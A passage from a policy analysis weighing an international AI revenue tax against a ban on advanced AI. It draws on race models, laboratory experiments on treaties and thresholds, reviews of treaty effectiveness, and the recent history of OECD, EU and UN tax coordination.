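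Tan's own solutions are closer to taxes than to a ban. One is to guarantee the follower a share of the value of safe AGI. In the example, a 40% share would remove the incentive to deploy too early. A common tax that shared AI profits between the United States and China would weaken that incentive and could make a ban easier to reach. But it couldn't share military dominance, which may be what each government fears losing most.

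The other solution is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. To fully deter premature deployment, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one state. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this if the catastrophe were global ruin, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

### When states disagree about the danger

Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both assume that the two states agree about the danger, and leave disagreement for later research. Such disagreement could easily undo a ban.

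One skeptical government is enough to restart a race, even if the other thinks the race is terrible. With the same values of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for catastrophe, one government might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 2%. The skeptical government expects to gain 0.8 by building superintelligence while its rival holds back, so it would break a halt. If the worried government knows this, it expects −2.6 from holding back and −1.8 from racing, so it races too.

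Penalties could persuade a state that doesn't fear AI to join a ban, but only if they cost it more than 80% of what it thinks winning the AI race is worth. Ordinary tariffs are far smaller than that. A revenue tax avoids this problem because a government that thinks AI is perfectly safe may still want the money.

Governments may also agree that AI is dangerous but trust only themselves to build it. If each state in Tan's example thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%, the advantage of leading at V = 20 rises from 6 to 26. Tan calls the extra 20 the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the most frightened governments may race hardest. Such a government would still keep to a halt it trusted, but would abandon the halt more readily if it had doubts.

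Roussel and colleagues see signs that fear of losing control is growing, including polls of Americans, warnings by researchers and the founding of AI safety institutes. These are reasonable evidence of growing concern, but they don't show that Washington and Beijing would rate the risk similarly. Official statements may not show this either, because the skeptical government in the example does best if its rival stops while it continues in secret, which gives it a reason to sound more worried than it is.

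## Laboratory negotiations and statistical studies of treaties

Game theory usually assumes that players pursue only their own interest, but real people often don't. Laboratory negotiations and studies of treaties show how people and states behave in practice. Almost none of this work is about AI, but it covers both a common price and a dangerous threshold.

### One commitment for everyone

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested the argument for a common price on 500 participants in Munich. The participants played in groups of four, and in most groups the players started with different amounts of money and gained different amounts from a shared project. As in Barrett's example with ten states, investing cost a player more than it returned to that player, but everyone gained if all invested.

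Before investing, players could join a three-minute negotiation, which took one of three forms. With individual commitments, each player chose and promised their own amount, as governments do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. With tailored commitments, the players had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each player, as governments tried to do at Kyoto. With a uniform commitment, each player proposed a minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on everyone who took part.

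The table gives investment as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| Negotiation | Players who took part (enforced) | Investment if the computer enforced promises | Investment if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| Tailored commitments | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform commitment | 82% | 83% | 52% |

Tailored negotiations did badly because only 43% of them ended in an agreement, although the agreements reached were ambitious. In a further experiment, all four players had the same money and payoffs, and uniform commitments lost their advantage over tailored ones (57% against 58%) because equal shares were the obvious choice. A uniform rule therefore helps most when the parties are unequal, as they would be in any negotiation over AI.

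This is good evidence for negotiating a single AI tax rate instead of letting each government pledge its own. It is much less useful for deciding between a tax and a ban, because a ban also has one rule for everyone. Adopting the lowest proposal also gives a lot of power to the least willing party. If the United States took part and proposed a rate of 0%, the common rate would be 0%. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognize this problem and suggest starting with a club of some of the main players. They mention the United States as a possible founder of a club for a carbon price, but it may be the last state to be persuaded to accept an AI tax.

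More than four fifths of the Munich players chose to negotiate, which is encouraging because Barrett's theory predicts that only small groups will cooperate. Other experiments are less encouraging. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that few players joined voluntary coalitions. Groups often came close to the best outcome when the rules forced everyone to bargain over the lowest common denominator, but nobody can force states to do that.

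### When people know where the danger begins

Supporters of a ban hope that fear of catastrophe will hold the treaty together. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether fear can do this in a game played by 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten.

Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip the group bought paid each member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

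If all ten bought 15 chips, each spent €6, received €7.50 and finished with €32.50. A student who bought none while the others bought 15 each would push the group below 150 and finish with €22.75. Nobody gained by cheating as long as the others did their share. Eight out of ten groups avoided the disaster. When the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided the disaster.

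Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. The students pledged an average of about 158 chips per group but bought only 77. Only one of the ten groups reduced its chance of disaster, from 100% to 93%, and the disaster still occurred.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then looked for the point at which cooperation fails. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012, so both sets probably come from the same sessions.

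| Where the threshold could lie (chips) | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The theory predicts a break between the second and third rows. Suppose the group is on course to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one student considers buying one expensive chip fewer. That saves €0.95, which is the price of the chip minus the student's own €0.05 from it. If the threshold lies within a range of 10 chips, the missing chip adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, so the student buys it. If the range is 20 chips, the expected cost is €0.75 and the student keeps the money. The dividing line is

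range = X / (c − b) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

where X is the loss, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is what each chip pays its buyer.

#### What this means for a ban

Taken at face value, the table counts strongly against a ban on advanced AI. An error of about 7% either way was enough to stop every group from reaching safety, and nobody knows within a factor of ten how much compute superintelligence would take. Governments can't solve this by writing a number into a treaty. In the game, the real threshold deterred cheating, but a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that might be a thousand times too strict wouldn't deter anyone from exceeding it slightly.

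But the dividing line also depends on how bad the disaster is. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, withholding a chip would have cost the student at least as much as it saved, even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Human extinction is presumably a larger loss relative to what a pause would sacrifice than €15 is relative to the price of a few chips. So the experiments show that an uncertain threshold ruins cooperation when the loss is only moderately larger than the cost of avoiding it, not that it always does.

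Governments would judge the size of the loss differently. One that thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that AI has any such threshold would treat the €95 loss as €9.50, and would cheat. The students who didn't know the size of their loss still knew it would be at least €10, so their uncertainty was very different from a dispute over whether the danger exists.

In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups contributed more when they knew that disaster was possible beyond an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold. Imprecise warnings about AI could therefore increase restraint, although perhaps not by enough.

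The students in all these games knew the odds. There are no agreed odds for AI, and it isn't clear how much that matters. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others find no significant difference.

#### Can a warning rescue cooperation?

Better safety tests might narrow the uncertainty as AI approaches a dangerous level. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a similar idea with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds, which is more realistic than a single decision because players could see whether the others kept their word. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 a round into a common account. If the account ended below the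 threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left.

Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received better information. Learning that the threshold was between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, but a range of $84 to $156 was not enough.

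This matters most for the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, under which states stop only when tests show danger. Those tests would have to be far more precise than today's. The experimental conditions were also favorable in one respect, since the warning always came before it was too late.

#### A common rate or a known limit

The Munich and Magdeburg results favor different agreements because falling short had different consequences in the two experiments. In Munich, a group that invested half of the best amount still got a good part of the benefit, just as a low revenue tax still raises some money. Munich players who negotiated a uniform commitment promised 89% of the best amount on average, which would be a very good result for a tax. In Magdeburg, a group that contributed 89% of the chips needed for safety got no protection.

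A ban is therefore more attractive than a tax when every state knows where the dangerous threshold lies, because each can see that its own cheating would be disastrous. If the threshold is unknown, a corrective tax meant to keep AI below it would have the same problem as a ban.

### Penalties that students could impose

If fear isn't enough to make countries cooperate, treaty members can penalize outsiders. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports an experiment on trade penalties with 600 German students in groups of five. Each student repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a common good or keep the money. Groups could also vote to link this choice to trade, so that contributors and free riders stopped trading with each other, which left both worse off.

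In the version with small gains from trade, if everyone else contributed, a student earned 14 points by contributing. Free riding earned 17 points without the link and 13 with it, so the penalties made contributing worthwhile. If nobody else contributed, a student earned 2 points by contributing and 9 by free riding.

When a single vote was enough to introduce the link, all twenty groups tried it, but fewer than half cooperated. Most of the groups that failed never recovered. Other groups needed four votes out of five to introduce the link, and anyone who voted for it then had to contribute. Only three quarters of these groups tried it, but those that did succeeded. When the gains from trade were larger and a single vote was enough, 15 of the 19 groups that tried the link also succeeded, so penalties work better when trade matters more.

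Groups that needed a majority vote but let the majority's members free-ride afterwards did no better than groups in which one student could decide. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority. An AI tax club or a ban that relied on trade penalties should therefore take effect only after enough states have signed to make joining the better choice for the rest, which would be less risky than starting with two or three enthusiasts.

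Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, made penalties costly to impose and let punished players retaliate. In Bologna, 315 students played in groups of three, each with a large, a medium and a small "nation". Members of a club contributed only if others did, and had to punish anyone who didn't. The possibility of a club raised the cooperation rate from 44% to 56%, though the increase was only marginally statistically significant. Punishment lowered average earnings from 14.8 to 13.7 points a round. Among players who refused to contribute, 60% chose to retaliate if punished.

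In the Bologna game, a penalty took four times as many points from a small nation as from a large one. Small nations did worst, earning 12.8 points compared with 15.3 when no club was possible. This result should worry a small country invited to join an AI tax club against American wishes. Countries enforcing a ban would face the same imbalance if they tried to punish the United States or China. However, a club that prevented a catastrophe could benefit its members far more than a trade war hurt them, a possibility the game did not include.

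### Experiments on an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the subject. Participants played in pairs. In each round they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk rose with how often that player had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

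The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. Looking through the data afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were falling behind. This is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, but it is consistent with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the laggard is harder to persuade to pause than the leader.

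The experiment suggests that a treaty would do more good by reassuring each side about the other than by telling both sides how dangerous AI is. However, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the two players had no treaty to sign. The experiment therefore shows what an agreement would have to overcome, but not whether one would work.

Policy games are richer but much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the impressions of facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about rival states and AI companies. The facilitators came to think that good outcomes often require rival states to guarantee each other's autonomy, and that such agreements are hard to write. If they are right, a tax or a compute limit would often not be enough without a promise about what the winner may do to the loser. But other facilitators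 might have drawn different lessons from the game.

### Which real treaties have worked

Researchers have measured the effects of many real treaties, where the stakes are real too. Steven Hoffman, who led a ten-year review of this research, told Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects. He explains in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for their results to be combined statistically.

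The main conclusion of the 2022 paper is its title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception and consistently worked as intended. The team found no such consistency in other fields, such as the environment and human rights. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore advise governments to consider adding enforcement mechanisms to treaties in the fields where treaties have mostly failed.

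This may favor a tax over a ban less than the resemblance of a tax to finance and a ban to arms control suggests, because the reason trade agreements work may not carry over to an AI tax. If France breaks a trade deal with the United States, the United States can raise tariffs on French goods only. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this direct reciprocity makes cooperation on trade fundamentally easier than cooperation on a shared good such as a stable climate. An agreement on AI taxes would have some of this reciprocity if states gave one another's companies protection from double taxation in return. It would have very little if the tax were meant to slow AI, since no state can withdraw the benefits of slower AI from only the state that cheats.

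Enforcement also increased investment in the Munich experiment, by 31 percentage points under a uniform commitment but only 11 under individual commitments and 14 under tailored ones. Enforcement may therefore help most in a treaty with one clear rule, whether that rule is a tax rate or a limit on AI. However, a computer enforced the commitments in the experiment, and participants could not refuse to comply.

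The review covers a small and possibly unrepresentative share of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. Researchers tend to study famous treaties with good data, and a treaty that works without attracting attention may leave little to measure.

### The selection problem

States mostly join treaties that require what they already intended to do, so it is hard to tell how much a treaty has changed their behavior.

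Suppose 100 states can join a treaty against a new weapon. Eighty have no interest in the weapon, and each has a 1% chance of building it. The other 20 want it, and each has a 50% chance. Seventy-five of the uninterested states and five of the interested ones sign, but the treaty doesn't change any state's chance of building the weapon. On average, about 4% of members will build it, compared with about 38% of non-members. A researcher who only compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty had cut the spread of the weapon by nine tenths.

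Better studies compare states that seemed equally interested before the treaty, or follow the same state before and after it joined. Neither method is completely reliable, because governments hide their intentions and often sign just when those intentions change. A 2016 plan for reviewing such studies, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed comparing results from different study designs, since a weaker method can distort the size of an effect.

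Selection can also hide a treaty's success. If the states with the worst pollution are the most eager to join an environmental treaty, members may still pollute more than outsiders even after the treaty has led them to cut back. Comparing members with outsiders also misses the effect of a weapons treaty that makes the weapon shameful everywhere, because outsiders give it up too. So the finding that most treaties failed could be too pessimistic for some fields, just as high compliance could overstate the effect of arms control treaties.

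The finding on enforcement has the same weakness. Governments may accept strict enforcement clauses mainly when they expect to comply, so their intentions may explain part of the good results. Adding such clauses to a ban on advanced AI might keep the United States and China from signing.

Selection would also affect a common AI tax, because states that were about to tax AI could agree to a minimum below their planned rate.

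### Students and rival powers

The students who lost the threshold game still went home with money, because the researchers had given each of them €20 to cover losses. Governments that fear human extinction might try harder to cooperate than students who fear losing €15. They could also offer each other more than numbers on a screen, and would have years to negotiate.

Other differences make the laboratory results too optimistic. In the climate games, no player could gain power over the others by cheating, and none began with decades of mistrust. The students who played also decided alone, while a president may need the consent of a legislature, the military and companies that would lose billions.

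Averages over past treaties are also limited because they describe agreements among many states, while a ban on advanced AI would depend mainly on the United States and China. Evidence that a typical environmental treaty changed little would be a reason for caution, but a ban could still hold if both countries feared AI more than they feared each other. Likewise, a long record of successful trade agreements is weak evidence that the United States would let other countries tax its most valuable companies.

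After each decision in the threshold and penalty games, the computer also showed every player exactly what the others had done, which no AI treaty can guarantee.

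## The record of international tax coordination

Governments negotiated for eight years over common rules for taxing multinational companies, and half of what they agreed never took effect. These OECD-led talks are the best test so far of whether states could agree on an AI tax. They involved nearly every large economy and a great deal of money, and many of the companies at issue were the American technology firms that an AI tax would also reach.

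### From 2013 to the 2021 deal

The rules that governments set out to change date back to the first model tax treaties, which the League of Nations drew up in 1928, as Bajpai recounts. Under such treaties, a country can usually tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory. A company that sells advertising to French users from abroad may therefore owe France very little tax.

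Companies can also shift profit on paper. Suppose a French subsidiary earns €100 million and pays a €90 million license fee to a sister company in a country with no corporate tax. France can then tax only €10 million.

The OECD talks began in 2013 with the aim of stopping profit shifting. A first round of reforms in 2015 made it harder, but governments couldn't agree on how to tax companies that have millions of customers in a country but no office there. In 2020 the first Trump administration broke off talks on that question. The Biden administration revived them a year later, partly because it wanted to raise corporate tax at home without driving companies abroad.

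In October 2021, 136 of the 140 countries and territories in the talks accepted a two-part deal. Pillar One covered sharing the largest companies' profits with the countries where their customers are, and Pillar Two was the 15% minimum tax. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused.

American officials had suggested a minimum of 21%. Ireland, which had attracted many American companies with a rate of 12.5%, joined the day before the deal, after negotiators had changed the wording from "at least 15%" to 15%. Roughly the same thing happened in Munich, where the least willing participant set the common level under a uniform commitment. The least willing government would probably also set the rate in negotiations over an AI tax.

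### Why Pillar One failed

Pillar One would have applied to around a hundred companies, those with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. The OECD estimated in 2023 that it would raise an extra $17–32 billion a year worldwide. In return, governments would have given up their digital services taxes.

It needed a new treaty because it contradicted thousands of existing ones. Negotiators published a text in 2023, which would take effect once at least 30 states, together holding at least 600 of 999 points, had ratified it. The points reflected how many of the affected companies had their headquarters in each state. The United States had 486, so the other states had only 513 between them and could not bring the treaty into force without it.

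American ratification would have required a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which was never likely. Governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing the treaty. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the whole deal had no force in the United States unless Congress enacted it.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiments, groups did better when penalties took effect only after enough members had committed themselves. Pillar One had a similar rule, but its threshold could not be met without the United States, which therefore had a veto. Negotiators could have set a lower threshold, but then France and the United States might both have taxed American companies on the same profit. Negotiators of an agreement to share AI profits would face the same choice, since American companies earn most of those profits.

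### How the minimum tax deals with holdouts

Pillar Two didn't need a treaty. Each government enacts the same model rules as ordinary domestic law, and they apply to groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year. A group works out its effective tax rate separately for every country where it operates. If the rate is below 15%, it owes the difference:

top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × profit

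Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%. It pays €9 million there, which leaves a top-up of €6 million. (This ignores the deductions that the real rules allow for wages and physical assets, which make the top-up smaller.)

The country where the subsidiary operates can collect the €6 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it. If that country hasn't adopted the rules either, other countries where the group operates can divide the money among themselves under the undertaxed profits rule.

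| Who has adopted the minimum tax | Company pays | Low-tax country collects | Other countries collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €9 million | €9 million | €0 |
| Other countries only | €15 million | €9 million | €6 million |
| Other countries and the low-tax country | €15 million | €15 million | €0 |

Once enough other countries have adopted the rules, the low-tax country can't help the company by staying out and only gives €6 million to other governments. In Barrett's ten-state example, by contrast, outsiders did better than members. The top-up also has an advantage over a tariff, because it brings in money for the country that collects it, while a tariff usually costs the country that imposes it something.

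This incentive seems to have worked. EU governments adopted the minimum tax in December 2022, after Poland and then Hungary had held it up for months, and most of them began charging it in 2024. Britain, Japan and South Korea started at about the same time. Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025, when it introduced one of 15% for large multinationals, probably because other governments would otherwise have collected the money. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore introduced 15% domestic top-up taxes in the same year.

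An AI tax could use the same idea. If Iceland hosted data centers and didn't tax compute, France could charge the missing tax on AI services that French customers buy from Iceland. But France would need to know how much compute went into each service, which is much harder to establish than a company's profit.

A ban has no equivalent mechanism. If a state outside the treaty trains a forbidden model, France can't make up for that the way it can collect a missing €6 million in tax. Treaty members can only penalize the outsider or use force.

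### The American exemption

The United States never adopted the OECD's rules. Since 2017 it has had its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits. This tax is more lenient because it averages across countries. If an American group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9% and another €100 million in one that taxes it at 21%, its average rate is 15%. Since 2026, groups with an average rate of about 14% or more have generally owed nothing under the American tax, so this group would owe the United States nothing. The OECD's rules apply to each country separately, so under them the group would still owe €6 million on its profits in the first country.

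Republicans in Congress objected most to the backstop, which would have let foreign governments tax an American company for paying too little on its profits inside the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the backstop or charged digital services taxes. The retaliatory tax would have raised those investors' American tax rates by five percentage points a year, up to twenty. In June the other members of the G7, which consists of seven rich democracies, agreed to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

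In January 2026 all 147 countries then negotiating agreed on the details of the side-by-side arrangement. It exempts a multinational if its parent company is in a country whose own tax rules are strict enough, and at first only the United States qualified. Neither the parent-country rule nor the backstop now applies to American groups, but domestic top-up taxes still do. A country that taxes an American-owned subsidiary at 9% can collect the other €6 million itself, but if it chooses not to, no third country can collect it.

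#### Preservation or hollowing out

The OECD presents the arrangement as a way to "preserve the gains achieved so far", and there is some basis for this. Domestic top-up taxes remain a primary part of the system, so a poor country that hosts a foreign factory keeps the first right to tax the factory's profit. German and Japanese groups still face all the rules. The package also simplifies the paperwork and includes a stocktake, due by 2029, of whether the exemption has distorted competition. The realistic alternative may have been a tax war in which several governments repealed the minimum tax.

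Critics can reply that the exemption removes much of the pressure that kept countries in the system. Suppose a low-tax country hosts two subsidiaries, one German-owned and one American-owned, each with €100 million of profit taxed at 9%. If the country repeals its domestic top-up tax, it loses €12 million in revenue. The German-owned company saves nothing, because Germany collects its €6 million. The American-owned company can now save up to €6 million, depending on what it owes under the American rules. Before 2026, neither company would have saved anything. A country that depends mainly on American investors therefore has a reason to repeal its top-up tax, and if several did so, the minimum tax would have much less effect.

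The exemption also gives German companies a reason to demand their own, because a German group now faces stricter rules than an American rival with the same profits.

The preservation reading is more accurate for now, because the countries with domestic top-up taxes can keep collecting them from everyone. But the exemption is a very bad precedent for an AI tax. American companies are only a fraction of the multinationals that the minimum tax covers, so the system can raise money without some of their profits. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are most of the Western AI industry, so an AI tax that exempted them would raise little outside China.

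The precedent is even worse for a ban, because a ban on advanced AI that exempted American companies would be pointless, whereas a minimum tax with a large exemption still raises revenue. But the United States sought its exemption to protect its companies and its tax base, and it might treat a ban differently if it came to see the ban as necessary for its own safety.

### Taxing digital companies without a deal

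Some governments introduced digital services taxes without waiting for an OECD agreement. A large technology firm owes these taxes even if it has no office in the country and makes no profit there. The figures below are approximate.

| Country | Rate | First charged | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | 2019 | €750 million (2024) |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2020 | £800 million (2024–25) |
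| Italy | 3% | 2020 | €450 million (2024) |
| Spain | 3% | 2021 | €300–400 million |
| Austria | 5%, on online advertising only | 2020 | over €100 million |

These are small sums for national governments. The British tax brings in about 0.1% of what the country's tax authority collects. An AI tax designed the same way would probably start small too, although its base could grow much faster.

The United States regards digital services taxes as discriminatory because their revenue thresholds exempt most local companies but apply to large American ones. In June 2026, one day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that imposes such a tax on American technology firms. The EU did not back down, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*.

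A tariff threat doesn't need to be very credible to deter a small tax. Suppose a tax would bring in €1 billion a year and the tariff would cost the country €20 billion. The tax is worth having only if the government thinks the chance of the tariff is below 5%. If the tax brought in €10 billion, the government could accept a risk of up to 50%. Threats therefore work best against new and modest taxes, and an AI tax would presumably start as one.

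How countries have responded to US threats over their digital services taxes has depended on how much they trade with the United States. Canada was due to collect its first payments on June 30, 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on June 27, and Canada gave up the tax two days later. About three quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States, compared with less than a tenth of France's goods exports. France has kept its tax since 2019 despite repeated threats.

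A common tax could make such threats less effective, since the United States would have to start a trade war with every member at once, and American importers and consumers would bear part of the cost. Irwin and colleagues rely on this argument when they propose a regional coalition for the token tax. The EU has recently tested it.

### The EU's 3% levy

The European Commission first proposed an EU-wide digital services tax in 2018, but governments shelved it to give the OECD talks a chance. On November 21, 2026, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, revived the plan as one way to pay for the EU's next seven-year budget. AFP's *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026) reports that the levy would take 3% of net revenue from online advertising, digital intermediation such as online marketplaces, and user data. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million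 in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million from digital activities in the EU.

As drafted, the levy would miss most of the AI industry's income. A company that showed advertisements in a chatbot would owe 3% of what advertisers paid. But the levy doesn't seem to cover subscriptions or tokens, which earn OpenAI and Anthropic most of their money. Even if the EU adopts the levy, governments would have to amend it to turn it into an AI tax.

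Estimates of the revenue from an EU digital levy range from €5 billion to €25 billion a year. Rudl (2026), in *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* ("Which direction the digital tax could take"), gives the lower figure. So does the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group that opposes the levy, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). That amount would cover about 2% of the proposed budget and, at a rate of 3%, implies taxable sales of about €167 billion. The higher figure comes from Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026), published earlier, in September. Raising that much at 3% would require €833 billion of sales, so the estimate is presumably based on a higher rate or a much broader base.

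The politics have shifted in the levy's favor. Germany used to resist a digital tax, partly to avoid provoking Trump, but is now reportedly open to one. Rudl connects this with Republican losses in the American midterms in November. Siegfried Mureșan, one of the European Parliament's budget negotiators, thinks those results have made trade threats less likely. The side-by-side arrangement has also given supporters an argument. Charter97's *Politico* (2026), a Belarusian news site's summary of Politico's reporting, reports French President Emmanuel Macron as saying that Europe has every right to impose the levy and that the United States isn't keeping to the OECD tax agreements.

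The American position has not changed. A State Department spokesperson said during the summit that Washington rejects any EU-wide digital services tax (Kitson, 2026, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*). Eleven trade associations representing large technology companies warned of retaliation.

An EU tax needs the consent of all 27 governments. France, Spain, Italy and Denmark support the levy, while Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant. Two days before Costa presented his plan, Sweden's Europe minister called new EU taxes in general "money taken from somewhere else" and asked for lower spending instead, according to AFP. Ireland has the most to lose, because it hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies. Its EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, said damaging companies' ability to compete and employ people would be "self-defeating",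 according to Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026).

EU leaders discussed the plan on November 26. The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026) quotes the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, as saying that night that the tax had "broad support" but that much work remained on the budget. The summit ended the next day without a deal. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had left early because he thought Costa's spending cuts were too small, so the tax wasn't the main obstacle. Leaders are due to return to the budget in December, but Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports serious doubt that they will agree by the end of the year. Even if they do, EU institutions would only be asked under Costa's plan to start work on a law and try to agree on it in 2027.

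Europe's revived tax proposal is mixed evidence for a regional AI tax. Governments returned to the proposal after eight years because they need money, and they are more willing to defy the United States than they were a year ago. But Ireland alone can block the plan, even if it has "broad support". Companies could also threaten to move their European headquarters, which would put pressure on host countries that have a veto.

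### The UN convention

Developing countries have long complained that the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, writes the world's tax rules. In 2022 the African Group at the United Nations, led by Nigeria, proposed the resolution that started separate UN tax talks. Poor countries have more at stake in these rules. Bajpai cites estimates that tax abuse costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets. Rich countries lose far more money, but their losses equal only 9% of their health budgets.

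The UN committee has to write the framework convention, the protocol on cross-border services and a protocol on tax disputes. It has published formal drafts of all three, and *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026) describes some optimism among supporters. The convention would have a standing conference of its members, which could keep negotiating after the text took effect. That would suit a fast-changing tax base like AI.

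Delegates began editing the text line by line at a session in New York in August 2026. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) calls this an important procedural gain, but reports no breakthrough on the main disputes over who may tax what and how much authority the OECD should keep. The sixth session opened in Nairobi on November 30 and runs until December 10. Three more sessions will follow in 2027, and the final texts are due at the General Assembly that September.

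The UN committee can decide by majority vote if it can't reach consensus, so no single government has a veto, as each EU member does over an EU tax. This is the main American objection. When the General Assembly approved the committee's terms of reference, only eight countries voted against: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU's members abstained. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025 and has said that it will reject any outcome.

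Majority voting makes it easier to agree on a text, but no state has to ratify the result. If 120 countries adopted a convention and the United States stayed out, those countries could still tax American companies on sales to customers there. A rule that let a country tax services sold to its residents from abroad could cover AI subscriptions without mentioning AI. Countries that have a tax treaty with the United States might have to break or renegotiate it first, but Brazil and Nigeria have no such treaty. Any country that imposed the tax would still be exposed to American tariffs.

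A ban would gain almost nothing from majority voting. The 120 countries could outvote the United States and China on its text, but nearly all the activity the ban was meant to stop would fall outside it.

### Taxes that European states have harmonized

EU governments have agreed on some common tax rules and kept them for decades. Since 1993, every member has had to charge a standard VAT rate of at least 15%. Germany raised its rate from 14% to 15% to comply, and Luxembourg had gone from 12% to 15% a year earlier, so the minimum had some effect. Members can charge more, and in 2025 their standard rates ranged from 17% in Luxembourg to 27% in Hungary.

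The EU's minimum rates for excise duties, which are taxes on particular goods such as fuel and alcohol, show how little a common tax can require. The minimum for beer of ordinary strength is about five cents per half-liter. The minimum for wine is zero because wine-producing countries would not accept more, so members can comply without taxing wine at all. The minimum for unleaded petrol is 35.9 cents a liter. Governments agreed on it in 2003 and still had not raised it by late 2025, although prices in general had risen by more than half. A fixed charge per million tokens could lose its value in the same way if raising it required unanimity.

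EU members had unusual reasons to cooperate on VAT. They wanted goods to move freely between them, which is difficult if taxes distort prices at every border. Countries had to accept the VAT rules to join, and the EU's court can fine a government that breaks them. A worldwide AI tax would have no such court, and countries would not gain access to a common market by adopting it.

VAT also applies to local and foreign sellers alike, so it is harder to describe as an attack on American companies. If EU members added a surcharge on AI services to their VAT, both OpenAI and the French developer Mistral would have to charge it. The United States might still object, since most of the money would come from American companies' sales, but its case would be weaker than against a tax with a €750 million revenue threshold.

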